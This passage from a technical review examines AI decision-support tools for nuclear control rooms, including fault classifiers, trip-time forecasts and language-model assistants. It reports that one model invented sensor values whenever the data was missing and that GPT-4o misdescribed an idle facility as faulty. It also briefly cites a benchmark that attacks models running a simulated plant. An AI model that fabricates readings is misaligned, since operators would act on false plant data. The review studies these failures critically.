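The scenarios also did not show how often COSS would raise a false alert during months of normal operation. Software that made an independent check every 18 seconds would make 4,800 checks a day. If it wrongly found a fault in one check out of 10,000, the crew would get a false alert about every two days from that system alone. A stricter test would reduce these alerts but take longer to detect a real leak. Operators' response to a warning would probably depend on how many earlier ones had been false.

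### Since the studies

The three-year project ended on 30 September 2017, according to *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Vilim, Thomas and Boring, 2017). Ulrich and colleagues still wanted to test PRO-AID on more systems and at other plants, which have different sensors. They also needed to translate its output into the language of plant procedures, and they expected that utilities would need changes to their operating licences.

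Argonne later applied PRO-AID to maintenance. A $500,000 award funded a pilot project with the engineering company LPI and the utility Dominion. Nguyen and colleagues, who include staff from both companies, tested the program on data from a working plant's feedwater system. It detected abnormal behaviour in two feedwater heaters just after the plant started up, and the plant operator later confirmed the diagnosis. This is evidence that PRO-AID can work with real sensors, but maintenance staff usually have more time to check a diagnosis than a control room crew has during a fault.

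In Menser's article, labelled fiscal year 2021, Vilim says the next step for COSS would be a trial on a plant's computer. Utilities were interested, but the main obstacle would be convincing regulators that the system would not distract operators. The 2017 studies provide little evidence on this, because operators raised the concern but the researchers did not report measuring distraction.

PRO-AID now includes a language model that explains its diagnoses. The applications Argonne currently lists include the simulator studies and equipment monitoring with data from two US utilities, but none is in a working control room.

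## The UNIST display of ranked diagnoses and time to trip

PRO-AID finds faults by checking readings against equations for flow and pressure. A machine-learned classifier learns to recognise each kind of fault from examples, so engineers do not have to write equations for it, but it can recognise only the kinds of fault in its training data. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026), from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea, describes a screen that would show operators such a classifier's diagnoses and the time left before a trip. Cho and Lee designed the screen to fit a commercial plant's existing displays but have not yet evaluated it with operators.

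### How Cho and Lee chose the contents

They began with ATHEANA, an NRC method for analysing human error, which divides an operator's work during an abnormal event into four stages. For each stage, they listed likely mistakes and the information that could prevent them:

- In monitoring and detection, operators could miss an important alarm or misjudge a faulty sensor. The software should therefore check the sensors and the entry conditions, which are the alarms and readings that tell a crew to start a particular procedure.
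- In situation assessment, operators could mistake the cause of the event, so they need a diagnosis and the reasons for it.
- In response planning, they could misjudge the available time and act too late, so they need the time to a trip and forecasts of key readings.
- In response implementation, they could skip a step or use the wrong control, so they need help with the procedure itself.

Cho and Lee then used the decision ladder, Jens Rasmussen's model of how people get from an alert to an action. In this model, an operator observes the plant, identifies its state, predicts the consequences and compares the options before choosing what to do. Cho and Lee conclude that software should support these steps instead of giving only a final answer. Finally, they sorted the information into items that operators should always see and items they could ask for.

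This derivation gives a reason for each item on the screen, but it does not prove that operators need these items or would use them in this order. The list pairs the time to a trip with forecasts of key readings, but Cho and Lee describe no panel that plots those forecasts, so an operator would see the predicted time without the predicted curve behind it.

### What appears first

Cho and Lee's slides use the example of rising water in the hotwell, the part of the condenser that collects water. When the software detects something abnormal, it lights a button that opens the diagnosis screen. The operator can then select items to see more detail.

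| Subject | On the main screen | After selecting an item |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The most likely event and its procedure number | Other candidates, with confidence levels |
| Time to a trip | The time left, with a colour for urgency | The readings that could cause a trip, and their margins |
| Causes | A plant diagram with contributing systems in red, orange or yellow | Key readings from the chosen system |
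| Procedure entry | Each entry condition marked true or false | Present values and setpoints |
| Sensor checks | Faulty sensors only | The readings concerned |

An operator would select the time panel and then one of the listed readings to open a trend graph showing how that reading is approaching a trip.

This order keeps the first view short, which might have eased the Idaho crews' concern about too many graphs. Operators can see what has probably happened and how urgent it is, then examine the evidence on the same screen. Because the display shows the time to trip, they also don't have to calculate it themselves, which people find difficult, especially when several readings are moving toward different limits.

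But a single time with a colour does not show how the estimate has changed. A sudden drop, like the one from 55 minutes to 20 in the worked example, means the plant is getting worse faster than the software expected or the earlier forecast was wrong. An operator who sees "20 minutes" would have to remember the earlier value to notice the drop.

Cho and Lee want operators to compare several candidate diagnoses, but the main screen shows only the most likely one. If the classifier gave 48% to one event and 45% to another, the operator would not see how close they were without selecting the result. In the Ohio State experiment, nurses kept following a prominent prediction even when the notes beside it did not support it. On the UNIST screen, some of the contrary evidence is not beside the prediction and appears only when the operator selects the result.

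The table of entry conditions is a useful check because it compares readings with fixed setpoints and does not depend on the classifier. However, the classifier is meant to recognise some faults before any alarm, when many entry conditions may still be false because the readings have not reached their setpoints. The conditions would also be false if the diagnosis were wrong. The trends could help an operator tell the difference, since the readings should soon move closer to their setpoints if the diagnosis is correct. A small trend graph beside each condition would make this check quicker.

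Cho and Lee say the layout reduces mental effort and strengthens situation awareness, but these are still predictions. They plan to connect the module to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### How the classifier reaches a diagnosis

Cho and Lee's slides cite *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025), from the same UNIST group, as an example of the diagnostic software available. Its classifier is a convolutional neural network, which scans images for local patterns. Shin and colleagues arranged 391 plant readings in a grid, like the pixels of a picture, and put readings from the same system next to one another so that the network could learn patterns within each system.

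The network receives two such grids, one with the present values and one with the change in each reading over the last five seconds. The second grid gives the classifier some information about direction, but five seconds is short. A tank level falling by 2 points a minute drops by 0.17 points in that time, and one falling by 0.1 points a minute drops by 0.008 points. Sensor noise could easily hide the smaller change. For slow faults, the classifier would have to rely mostly on how far the readings had already moved.

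Shin and colleagues generated 425 runs on a plant simulator, covering normal operation and 15 faults, such as a leaking steam generator tube. Each run lasted 60 seconds. On 315 new runs, the classifier was right 99.98% of the time. These runs came from the same simulator and included only faults the classifier had been trained on, so the result does not show how it would perform in a real plant or with an unfamiliar fault.

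The last layer of the network gives every event a score and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in an event = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for all events

If a classifier uses softmax and scores three events 4, 1 and 0, their confidences are about 94%, 5% and 2%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same confidences, because only the differences between the scores matter. The classifier can therefore give 94% to an event that fits the readings badly, as long as the other events fit even worse. Cho and Lee do not explain how they calculate their confidence levels, but if they use softmax, operators should treat a high figure as a comparison between known events, not as the probability that the diagnosis is right.

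### What the coloured systems mean

Shin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which readings led to a diagnosis. The method works backward through the network from the diagnosed event's score, dividing that score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The interface can then highlight the systems whose readings received the largest shares.

Shin and colleagues kept only the contributions that supported the diagnosis, so that conflicting information would not confuse operators. This simplifies the display, but an operator who suspects the diagnosis is wrong needs to know which readings counted against it.

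Some of the remaining contributions seemed unrelated to the fault. For a steam generator tube leak, the three systems ranked most relevant included essential service water, which was not among the procedure's entry conditions. Shin and colleagues removed such results with a model of mass and energy flow through the plant. The model traces the paths along which the diagnosed fault could affect other systems. The software adds the contribution scores along each path, keeps the path with the highest total and hides every system outside it. For the tube leak, the final display dropped service water and added the pressurizer.

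The filtered explanation is easier for operators to understand but describes the classifier less accurately. If the network did use service water readings to recognise a tube leak, an engineer would want to know why, because the network might have learned a quirk of the simulator that would not exist in a real plant.

The filter could also make a wrong diagnosis look convincing. It starts from the diagnosed event and searches for a physical path that fits, so it would give even a wrong diagnosis a physically sensible explanation, and it could hide the systems that did not fit. The paper's three case studies all involve correct diagnoses, so they do not test this.

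Shin and colleagues tested whether the contribution scores reflected how the network worked. They replaced up to ten of the most relevant readings with their normal values and measured how much the network's performance fell. On their scale, a lower total means the method found more of the readings that mattered. Relevance propagation scored 9.38, compared with 9.60 and 9.96 for two other methods. If a score of 10 means perfect performance throughout, the network kept about 94% of its performance on average after these replacements. Its diagnoses must therefore depend on many readings, so a few highlighted systems can explain only part of a diagnosis.

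Even an explanation that is completely faithful to the network can be wrong about the plant. In one case study, the network recognised a loss of condenser vacuum partly from a rising temperature at the inlet of a feedwater heater. Shin and colleagues suggest that such a sign could give operators a new insight, because the procedure does not list it. But the network learned only that this reading helps separate the 15 faults in its training data. If a sixteenth fault also raised the inlet temperature, the network might misdiagnose it as a loss of condenser vacuum and correctly give that temperature as the reason.

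### Forecasting the time to a trip

Cho and Lee do not report how their module calculates the time to a trip, or how accurate or uncertain the result is. Other Korean researchers have published several methods for calculating it, all tested on simulated data.

*Prediction of Remaining Trip Time in Nuclear Power Plants* (Oh, Park and Na, 2023) describes software that predicts the time to trip directly. The software first diagnoses one of eight faults, then uses a separate time model for that fault. These models were more accurate than a single model for all eight, but a wrong diagnosis would select the wrong time model. An operator might then take a plausible time as support for the diagnosis, although the time was calculated from that diagnosis.

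When the software finds no fault, it sets the time to trip to 1,800 seconds, the longest period in the training data. In one test, a pressurizer safety valve failed after 30 seconds and the reactor tripped 192 seconds later. The time to trip would therefore have dropped abruptly from 30 minutes to about three. A display that used this method should show "no trip expected" when there is no fault, since "1,800 seconds" looks like a warning that the reactor will trip in half an hour.

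Another method is to forecast the readings and find when the first one will reach its setpoint. *Development of Remaining Trip Time Prediction Algorithm for Abnormal Situations* (Kim and Kim, 2023) does this for ten readings that can trip a reactor. Its network makes 100 slightly different forecasts from the same data, and their spread gives a range for the time. In one test with a stuck-open relief valve, the predicted time to a low-pressure trip was 2,080 seconds, with a 95% range of 2,040 to 2,120, and the actual time was 2,100.

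Some papers forecast readings without converting them into a time to trip. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Future Trends of NPP Parameters* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024) forecasts how the plant would behave with and without the operator's latest action. *Optimizing Latent Dimension for Long-Horizon Forecasting in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the forecast to two and a half hours and names the margin to a trip as a future use. *Probabilistic Prediction of Nuclear Power Plant Transients via TimeGrad-inspired Diffusion Modeling* (Lee, Cho and Seo, 2026) forecasts conditions after a large pipe break, when the reactor would already have tripped.

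| Study | Simulated data | Forecast | How far ahead | Reported error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Eight faults | Time to a trip | 30 minutes | Within 5% in one test run | None |
| Kim and Kim | 50 runs of one fault | Ten readings and the time to a trip | 40 minutes | 1.93% on average for the readings | 95% range |
| Jung and colleagues (2024) | Two types of accident and false trips | 25 readings | 10 minutes | 0.019 | None |
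| Lee and colleagues | 3,000 large pipe breaks | Three readings | 2 hours | 0.026 | 80% range |
| Jung and colleagues (2026) | Emergency scenarios | 25 readings | 2.5 hours | 0.025 at best | None |

The last three errors are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The 2024 study scales each reading from 0 to 1 over its range, and the two 2026 studies appear to use a similar scale. The forecasts cover different events and readings, so the table cannot show which method is best.

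A small average error can still matter near a limit. Kim and Kim's low-pressure setpoint is about 13.8 MPa. For a reactor at 15.5 MPa, an error of 1.93% would be 0.3 MPa, or about 18% of the margin to the trip. The 3,000 test datasets they report are also overlapping pieces of only ten runs, with valve openings in the same range as the training runs.

In the 2026 study, Jung and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if no more than 10% of its points were off by over 10% of the reading's range. By this measure, their best version succeeded 98.5% of the time. But 10% of a two-and-a-half-hour forecast is 15 minutes, so a forecast could be badly wrong for the 15 minutes around a setpoint and still count as a success.

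The forecasting method in the same study can smooth away changes in direction. Forecasting 25 readings at 1,500 future moments requires 37,500 values, so the software compresses each possible future into a short list of numbers, predicts that list and expands it into full curves. When the list had only four numbers, the software smoothed out some of the more complex curves and the error rose to 0.072. With 24, it recovered their shapes much better. A smoothed curve may look reliable to an operator even when it omits an important change in direction.

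Ranges can also be too narrow. Lee and colleagues' 80% range should have contained the true value 80% of the time but did so only 65% of the time. They recognised the problem and suggested ways to improve the model. If a control room display used such a range, a crew could plan for a worst case milder than what actually happens.

### Events outside the training data

A classifier trained on three accidents will normally assign a fourth to one of those three, often with high confidence. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, tried to prevent this by adding an "unknown" answer. Their method, OpenMax, compares the network's scores for a new event with its typical scores for each known accident. If the new scores are far from all of the typical ones, OpenMax moves most of the score to "unknown".

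Suppose a classifier scores three known accidents 4, 1 and 0, and OpenMax removes 90% of every score because the input matches each accident very poorly. The scores become 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the 4.5 points removed go to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 96%, whereas the original classifier would have given the first accident 94%.

Kim and colleagues trained networks on two types of accident and tested whether OpenMax could recognise a third as unfamiliar. In most cases it identified more than 98% of the unfamiliar examples. When the unfamiliar accident was a broken steam line, though, the result depended heavily on the activation function, a basic part of the network's design. One version identified 99% of the examples, another 89% and a third only 38%. All three had classified the familiar accidents perfectly, so the difference did not show up in their ordinary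 test scores.

The researchers also chose OpenMax's settings by looking at the results for the unfamiliar accident, which developers cannot do for an event nobody has foreseen. Kim and colleagues suggest finding reasonable settings by leaving out known accidents one at a time, but a truly new event might behave differently from any of them.

### Faulty sensors and differences from the real plant

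A faulty sensor can affect the diagnosis, the contribution scores and the forecast at once. Cho and Lee acknowledge that classifiers are sensitive to such faults, and their screen would warn operators of any the software detected. If the software missed a fault, the panel would show no warning, just as when every sensor is working.

Oh and colleagues included three instrument failures among their eight faults. In the simulations, these failures led to trips, probably because the automatic controls responded to the false readings. Removing a bad reading from the display would not stop the controls from responding to it, so operators would also need to know whether a control system was still using it.

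The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) reports that NPP-GPT, a forecasting system adapted from a pre-trained language model, remained robust when researchers added noise or removed data. A sensor stuck at a believable value could be harder to handle because its readings would show no obvious sign of a fault.

Even with perfect sensors, a real plant differs from its simulator because pumps wear and instruments respond at different speeds. None of these nuclear studies measured how much accuracy their software lost in moving from simulated to real plant data. The closest evidence comes from industrial robots. *FactoryNet* (2026) trained a detector on simulations and tested it on a real robot carrying the wrong load. It measured how often the detector scored a faulty case higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector achieved 0.61 with the original simulator, and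 0.91 to 0.98 after researchers calibrated the simulator for that fault. The test covered only one fault on one robot, and a nuclear utility could seldom collect real examples of the accidents it most wants to detect.

### When operators act on the forecast

A warning about a trip should lead the crew to prevent it, and their actions may make the forecast wrong. Oh and colleagues trained their software on runs in which nobody intervened, so it predicts the time left if the crew does nothing. Software trained on runs with operator actions might show a longer time because its predictions would include the effect of such actions. An operator who did not know this could wait for an improvement that depended on their own action. The screen therefore needs to show whether the predicted time assumes that operators will act.

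Jung and colleagues' 2024 model deals with this by plotting one curve for what would have happened without the latest action and another for what should happen after it. If an operator opens a valve to lower the pressure, the gap between the curves shows how much the action should help. This could address a problem Woods found in early tests of safety displays, where crews struggled to see the effects of their actions. But the model isolates only the latest action, so it would not separate the effects of several actions taken in sequence.

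In *Advanced Prediction of Nuclear Power Plant Transients via Operator Action-Timing Feature Engineering* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that forecasts improved when the software was given the timing of operators' actions, instead of only whether a system was on or off. They kept timing as an input in their 2026 model. In the simulations, they knew the schedule in advance, but a crew in a real accident may not know when it will finish a step or whether a pump will start. Operators could still use such a model to compare plans, such as starting a pump in five minutes or in twenty.

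## Language models that describe the state of the plant

The UNIST screen gives each kind of information a fixed place, so an operator can see at once if the time to a trip is missing. A paragraph has no such layout, so if a language model describes a falling water level but omits how fast it is falling, nothing on the screen shows that the rate is missing.

The advantage of a language model is that operators can ask about things the designers did not anticipate, such as whether changes in two systems could have the same cause. But how useful the answer is depends on the question. An operator who thought the emergency injection was excessive, as one did at Three Mile Island, might ask how to reduce the flow and get a correct answer, when they needed to ask whether the reactor had enough water.

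Researchers have tried designs that leave different amounts of judgement to the language model. In some, other software finds the fault and the model only explains it, while in others the model interprets the sensor readings itself.

### Explaining a diagnosis from other software

In 2024, Dave and colleagues connected PRO-AID, which finds faults by checking readings against physical equations, to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Their system works in four steps:

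1. PRO-AID regularly writes files containing recent readings, the residuals that have moved away from zero and any diagnosis.
2. A program called the symbolic engine links these to a map of the sensors and possible faults behind each residual. It also calculates statistics such as the average and spread of recent readings.
3. The symbolic engine selects what to put in the prompt, the text that the language model receives. GPT-4 could handle only about 12 pages at a time, though newer models can take far more.
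4. The operator asks a question, and GPT-4 answers it from the prompt.

In the trial on the sodium test loop, GPT-4 correctly named the temperature sensor whose readings staff had falsified and listed the residuals that pointed to it. When the researchers asked why it had ruled out the other faults, it replied that each would have disturbed a different set of residuals. This was correct, but it did not list those sets, so an operator could not have checked the reasoning from the answer alone.

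The researchers also asked about individual sensors. For the faulty one, the reply described a sudden rise in the average and the spread "after the 11th data point", but did not give the size of the rise in degrees or the time it happened. For a healthy sensor nearby, the reply described a steadily rising average and increasingly inconsistent readings, then concluded that the sensor was "operating normally".

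Dave and colleagues count this second answer as correct, and the sensor was working. However, a working sensor can measure a process that is going wrong. An operator who read only the conclusion would not learn that the temperature was rising, and one who read the whole reply would find that its evidence seemed to contradict its conclusion. The trial covered one fault, and Dave and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 answered correctly when they repeated a question.

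Later systems also divide the work between diagnostic tools and a language model. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a system for a nuclear application that stores the plant's parts and their relations in a network called a knowledge graph. The software answers some questions by running diagnostic tools on this graph, and others by copying part of the graph into the prompt for the language model to reason about. Engineers can expect the same result when they rerun a diagnostic tool, but a language model may reason differently the next time, so operators would need to know which of the two produced an answer.

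Argonne National Laboratory now also uses an image-processing model to turn piping diagrams into the plant description PRO-AID needs. This saves manual work but adds a source of error. If the image-processing model left out a branch of pipe, PRO-AID's equations would describe the plant incorrectly, and the language model would then give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

### Putting live readings in the prompt

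Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the language model a larger role in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*. Their test facility at Texas A&M University uses three connected loops of pipe to imitate a reactor, with electric heaters of up to 15.7 kilowatts (kW) in place of nuclear fuel. An operator can ask in ordinary language whether it is safe to raise the power.

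The software then reads the sensors, calculates the total power and writes the values as a labelled list. It adds predictions from a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the facility. It sends the list to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the operator's question and the facility's limits (80 °C for the coolant and 200 °C for the heaters). GPT-4o has no other tools, so it must do any comparison or arithmetic itself.

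The prompt that Lim and colleagues print contains only the present value of each reading, so GPT-4o could not tell whether a reading was rising or falling. For example, a heater at 150 °C could be cooling, or it could be warming by 10 °C a minute and five minutes from its limit, and the prompt would be the same. The digital twin had simulated nearly six minutes of heating, but it did not fill this gap because the prompt included only the values at which the facility would eventually settle.

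In the printed test, the facility was idle and its loops were at about 26 °C. The user asked about a power increase that would need roughly 5 kW of heating. The prompt labelled the digital twin's predictions for that higher power as "expected" values. GPT-4o compared the idle facility with them and described the power as "significantly lower than expected" and the low temperatures as a sign of "insufficient heat generation". Nothing was wrong, because nobody had raised the power yet. In a control room, a reply like this could send a crew looking for a nonexistent fault.

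Lim and colleagues write that GPT-4o recommended steps of 5%, with a 30-second pause after each, and explained why the power was zero although the instruments showed a voltage and a current. The printed reply contains neither the recommendation nor the explanation, and advises only gradual adjustment. They also report that the model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, but give no success rate.

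The digital twin also predicted temperatures 2 to 4 °C too low. With an upper limit, this error makes the margin look larger than it is, although Lim and colleagues describe it as conservative and adding to safety. One heater would have reached 93.0 °C, not the predicted 89.6 °C. The difference is trivial that far below the 200 °C limit, but a language model given only the prediction would overstate the margin in the same way at 195 °C.

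### Limiting advice by the operator's chance of error

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose restricting what the software can do when an operator is likely to make a mistake. Their system consists of several programs, which they call agents:

- A neural network identifies the event from the plant's readings.
- One agent finds the right procedure and works out which screens and buttons each step requires.
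- Another simulates human attention and memory to estimate how long the operator will need.
- A third uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error under the present conditions.
- A safety gate combines these estimates into a single risk.

The system may help the operator move between screens if the risk is low. If the risk is high, it can only suggest actions, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

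Part of the risk is the chance that the operator will run out of time. Xiao and colleagues assume that the time needed follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses, and set its shape parameter at 0.28. For a fixed amount of available time, this gives

chance of running out of time = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median time needed) ÷ 0.28)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. At minute 5 of the worked example, the coolant is 10.3 minutes from boiling, but dividing the margin by its present rate gives 20 minutes. If the median operator needs eight minutes, the true chance of running out of time is about 18%. With the estimate of 20 minutes, it appears to be 0.05%. An error in the time margin could therefore make the gate treat a dangerous situation as a safe one.

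The gate also measures the risk that the operator will make a mistake, which is different from the risk that the advice is wrong. An operator with plenty of time and a light workload could receive bad advice with a low risk score. When the score is high, the system relies on approval from an operator it rates as overloaded, who may be unable to check the advice.

The error estimate may also be too slow. It can take up to 150 seconds, and at minute 10 of the worked example the crew has only about five minutes.

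Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. They report recruiting three graduate students, but later in the paper they mention six participants. The students followed shutdown procedures for 20 to 40 minutes each. Xiao and colleagues write that the predicted times "tightly aligned" with the students' recorded actions, but give no figure for the error. They also conclude that the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but their results include no case in which the gate stopped one.

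### Controlling where the numbers come from

The most thorough test of such safeguards comes from electricity grids. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for transmission network control rooms. The language model can choose an analysis program and its settings, but a separate governing layer checks every request and supplies every number.

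When a program returns a result, the layer gives it an identifier such as F1. The model writes "F1" in its answer, and the layer replaces this with the value, its unit and time. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead. The layer also requires the operator's approval before any action that has effects beyond the conversation.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on a model of the Greek grid. With the layer in place, the numbers in all 199 answers came from the underlying programs or the operator's request. Without it, the same language model gave properly supported numbers in 107 of 273 answers (39.2%) and invented values in all 30 runs where the requested data was missing. A language model could likewise invent a reading when a nuclear operator asks about a sensor that has failed.

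The 39.2% comes from a fairly small model, with 12 billion parameters, after the researchers had removed the whole layer, so it is not a general measure of how often language models invent numbers. When they removed only the two stages that summarise results and check the numbers in answers, 93.2% of the answers to numerical tasks were still properly supported, so the rest of the layer was evidently preventing many unsupported answers.

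The layer worked for all four language models tested, over 1,416 runs, and took no more than 16 milliseconds per request. By contrast, safeguards helped some models more than others in NRT-Bench, a test, cited by Mylonas and colleagues, that attacks language models running a simulated nuclear plant.

A genuine number can still be the wrong one if the model chooses the wrong program or settings, which it did 11 times on ordinary tasks in a longer series of 590 runs. The layer also leaves the wording around the numbers to the model, so an answer that described the pressure as "stable at 10 MPa" could pass every check on its number even if the pressure was falling.

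### How well models describe trends

Tonday Rodriguez, Saderkeen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Driven Fault Detection and Diagnostic in Nuclear Power Plants*, asked language models to describe trends directly. They graphed up to about five simulated plant readings separately and gave each graph to a model that can process images. They then joined the descriptions and trained a second model to identify the fault from the text.

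The best version identified 92.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 94.7% for a neural network that used the original numbers. Turning the graphs into words therefore lost little of the information needed to tell the faults apart. The words could still have described the trends incorrectly, however. If the first model always called a slow fall "stable", the second could learn to associate "stable" with the fault that caused the fall.

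The second model may not have been trained on all the words for direction, because the researchers first removed common words that they considered uninformative. Some widely used lists of such words include "up", "down" and "not".

Tonday Rodriguez and colleagues scored the descriptions by length and by how predictable the wording was. They judged correctness only by looking at examples. One example described a release of radioactive gas as "relatively stable with some fluctuations over time", and another described "a steady increase". Neither gave a rate, and the graphs were marked in data samples instead of minutes. The researchers had asked for broad trends in two or three sentences, so the missing rates were partly their choice.

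The model also received each graph separately, so it could not describe how two readings moved relative to each other. In the worked example, it could report both falls correctly without showing that the subcooling margin was shrinking.

These models were small, and newer ones may describe graphs better. To find out, researchers would need to score whether a description correctly states which way the readings are moving, how fast, and how they relate to each other.

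### How a true sentence can mislead

A description can mislead an operator without containing a false statement. Each sentence below would be true in both of the situations beside it.

| Sentence | One situation | Another situation |
|---|---|---|
| The subcooling margin is shrinking. | It is shrinking by 0.4 °C a minute, 15 minutes before boiling. | It is shrinking by 2.7 °C a minute, 20 seconds before boiling. |
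| The tank level has been stable for five minutes. | The level is constant. | The level has fallen by half a point and will keep falling. |
| At the last update, the margin was 11 °C. | The update has just arrived. | The update is two minutes old and the margin is now 7.5 °C. |
| The low letdown flow is consistent with a blockage. | The line has a blockage. | The line has a leak. |

Calling a level "stable" means little without giving the period it covers. A tank might start at 60% and fall by 0.1 points a minute, in a plant that trips when the level reaches 20%. A model that received only the last five minutes of readings could call the level stable every time an operator asked. Each answer would seem right on its own, but after six hours the level would be down to 24%. A longer window would reveal the fall but could hide a sudden change in the last minute.

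Old information is a particular risk in a conversation. The system that Dave and colleagues built can save earlier answers in the prompt so that an operator can ask follow-up questions. If the plant has changed since, the prompt may contain both the old description and the new readings, and a reply to "Is it still falling?" could draw on either. Unlike a gauge, which replaces its old value, a chat window also keeps old answers on the screen beside new ones, and a busy operator may read the wrong one.

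Written explanations also tend to give a single cause. In the Idaho letdown test, for example, both a break and a blockage fitted the readings. If a language model turned PRO-AID's ranked list of faults into an account of only the most likely one, the operator would no longer see that another fitted nearly as well.

A model given the Three Mile Island readings might have pointed out that an open relief valve would explain both the hot drain pipe and the high pressurizer level. It might instead have restated the crew's own explanations in better prose, particularly if their questions assumed the valve was shut.

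### A test of reactor knowledge

A model that is accurate on reactor physics should be less likely to accept an impossible explanation. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested this accuracy with the general fundamentals examination that US operator candidates took until 2021. They used 14 past papers with 697 usable questions, half for pressurised water reactors and half for boiling water reactors. A candidate needs at least 80% to pass a paper, without rounding up.

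The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model that runs on a single workstation, because many utilities cannot send plant information to an outside company. They also trained a version of it on 3,577 other questions, with explanations written by a stronger model. In some tests, they added relevant passages from engineering handbooks to the prompt.

| Version | Correct answers | Papers passed |
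|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| Original model with handbook passages | 64.56% at best | 0 of 14 |
| Trained model | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Trained model with handbook passages | 79.77% at best | 8 of 14 |

The best version came close to the pass mark but did not reach it reliably. It answered 82.5% of the text-only questions correctly and 68.4% of those with a figure. The two groups covered different topics, so the figures may not fully explain the gap. On one exam paper, this version scored 11 points below its own average, compared with 4 points for the original model. Hwang and colleagues attribute the larger shortfall to topics missing from the training questions, and warn that an assistant in use would give no sign that its training had missed a topic.

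The examination covers components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. It leaves out emergency procedures and the rules of a particular plant. Human candidates must also pass an operating test and a written test about their own plant. Hwang and colleagues therefore limit their claims to general knowledge.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can judge where a plant is heading. Each question supplies the relevant facts and four possible answers, and those facts stay fixed. In a control room, someone has to decide which readings matter, notice how they have changed and recognise a failed sensor before the situation changes again. A model may correctly state that water boils at a lower temperature when pressure falls, yet miss that the coolant is getting closer to boiling if its prompt contains readings from only one moment.

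### Whether operators would trust the answers

No licensed reactor operators took part in these tests, so the tests do not show whether a crew would notice a misleading answer. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers to find out what might affect operators' trust in language models. They identified four main factors: the model's trustworthiness, its performance, the operator's skill and the risk the operator perceives.

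One analysis in the review found that people's trust in AI depended on its performance and reliability, but also on its reputation and on how human it seemed. A language model can therefore gain trust by seeming human, which doesn't show whether it has reported the pressure correctly. When the stakes were high, people relied more on automation in some studies and less in others. In one study, higher risk made people more accurate, but they spent longer checking the automation's answers, which a crew with five minutes left may not have time to do.

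Yamani and colleagues were testing colours that indicate how confident a model is in its answer, and planned to compare students with staff at Idaho National Laboratory. They had no results to report in June 2025. They note that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation relate to trust in language models. If a whole paragraph has a single colour, operators might not see that the sensor reading is certain but the explanation is a guess.

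### What US plants use

US plants already use language models, mainly to search documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the US fleet. It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that these groups chose the company through a competition.

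*Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the company's description of the two tools available at launch. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of relevant past events and lets staff ask questions about them. Plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

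According to Nuclear Engineering International, NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check. This works well for documents, because the cited page does not change while someone reads it. But an operator has to check a statement about the live plant against instruments, and by then the correct answer may have changed.

EPRI planned for NIVA to do more than search. Austin's (2026) slides for a March NRC meeting, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, list better decision support among the aims and mark all the screenshots as unverified output. But the company describes the launched tools without mentioning any connection to live sensor readings, so they are not operator support systems like PRO-AID or the UNIST screen.

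Document search could still influence a crew's judgement. An operator might describe symptoms and ask for similar past events. If the description left out a drop in pressure, the assistant could return accurate records of the wrong kind of event.

Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which connects to a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. In November 2024, the company announced Neutron's installation at Diablo Canyon in California. Employees of the utility Southern Nuclear have built their own assistants with Microsoft's Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) shows two managers using one to review measures of plant performance, which is less urgent than watching a reactor.

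Atomic Canyon has partnered with Idaho National Laboratory to develop tests for nuclear AI because the company considers existing tests inadequate for the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. The company is also developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and planned to start a pilot in late 2026. Troubleshooting starts from what the equipment is doing now, so staff would have to type in the readings unless the company connects the assistant to the plant's sensors.

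## Designing displays that keep direction visible

Software that interprets live readings has to show its results to the crew on a display. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria that NRC staff use to review control room displays in the United States. The criteria are not legal requirements, and reviewers can accept a design that departs from them.

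### The NRC's display guidelines

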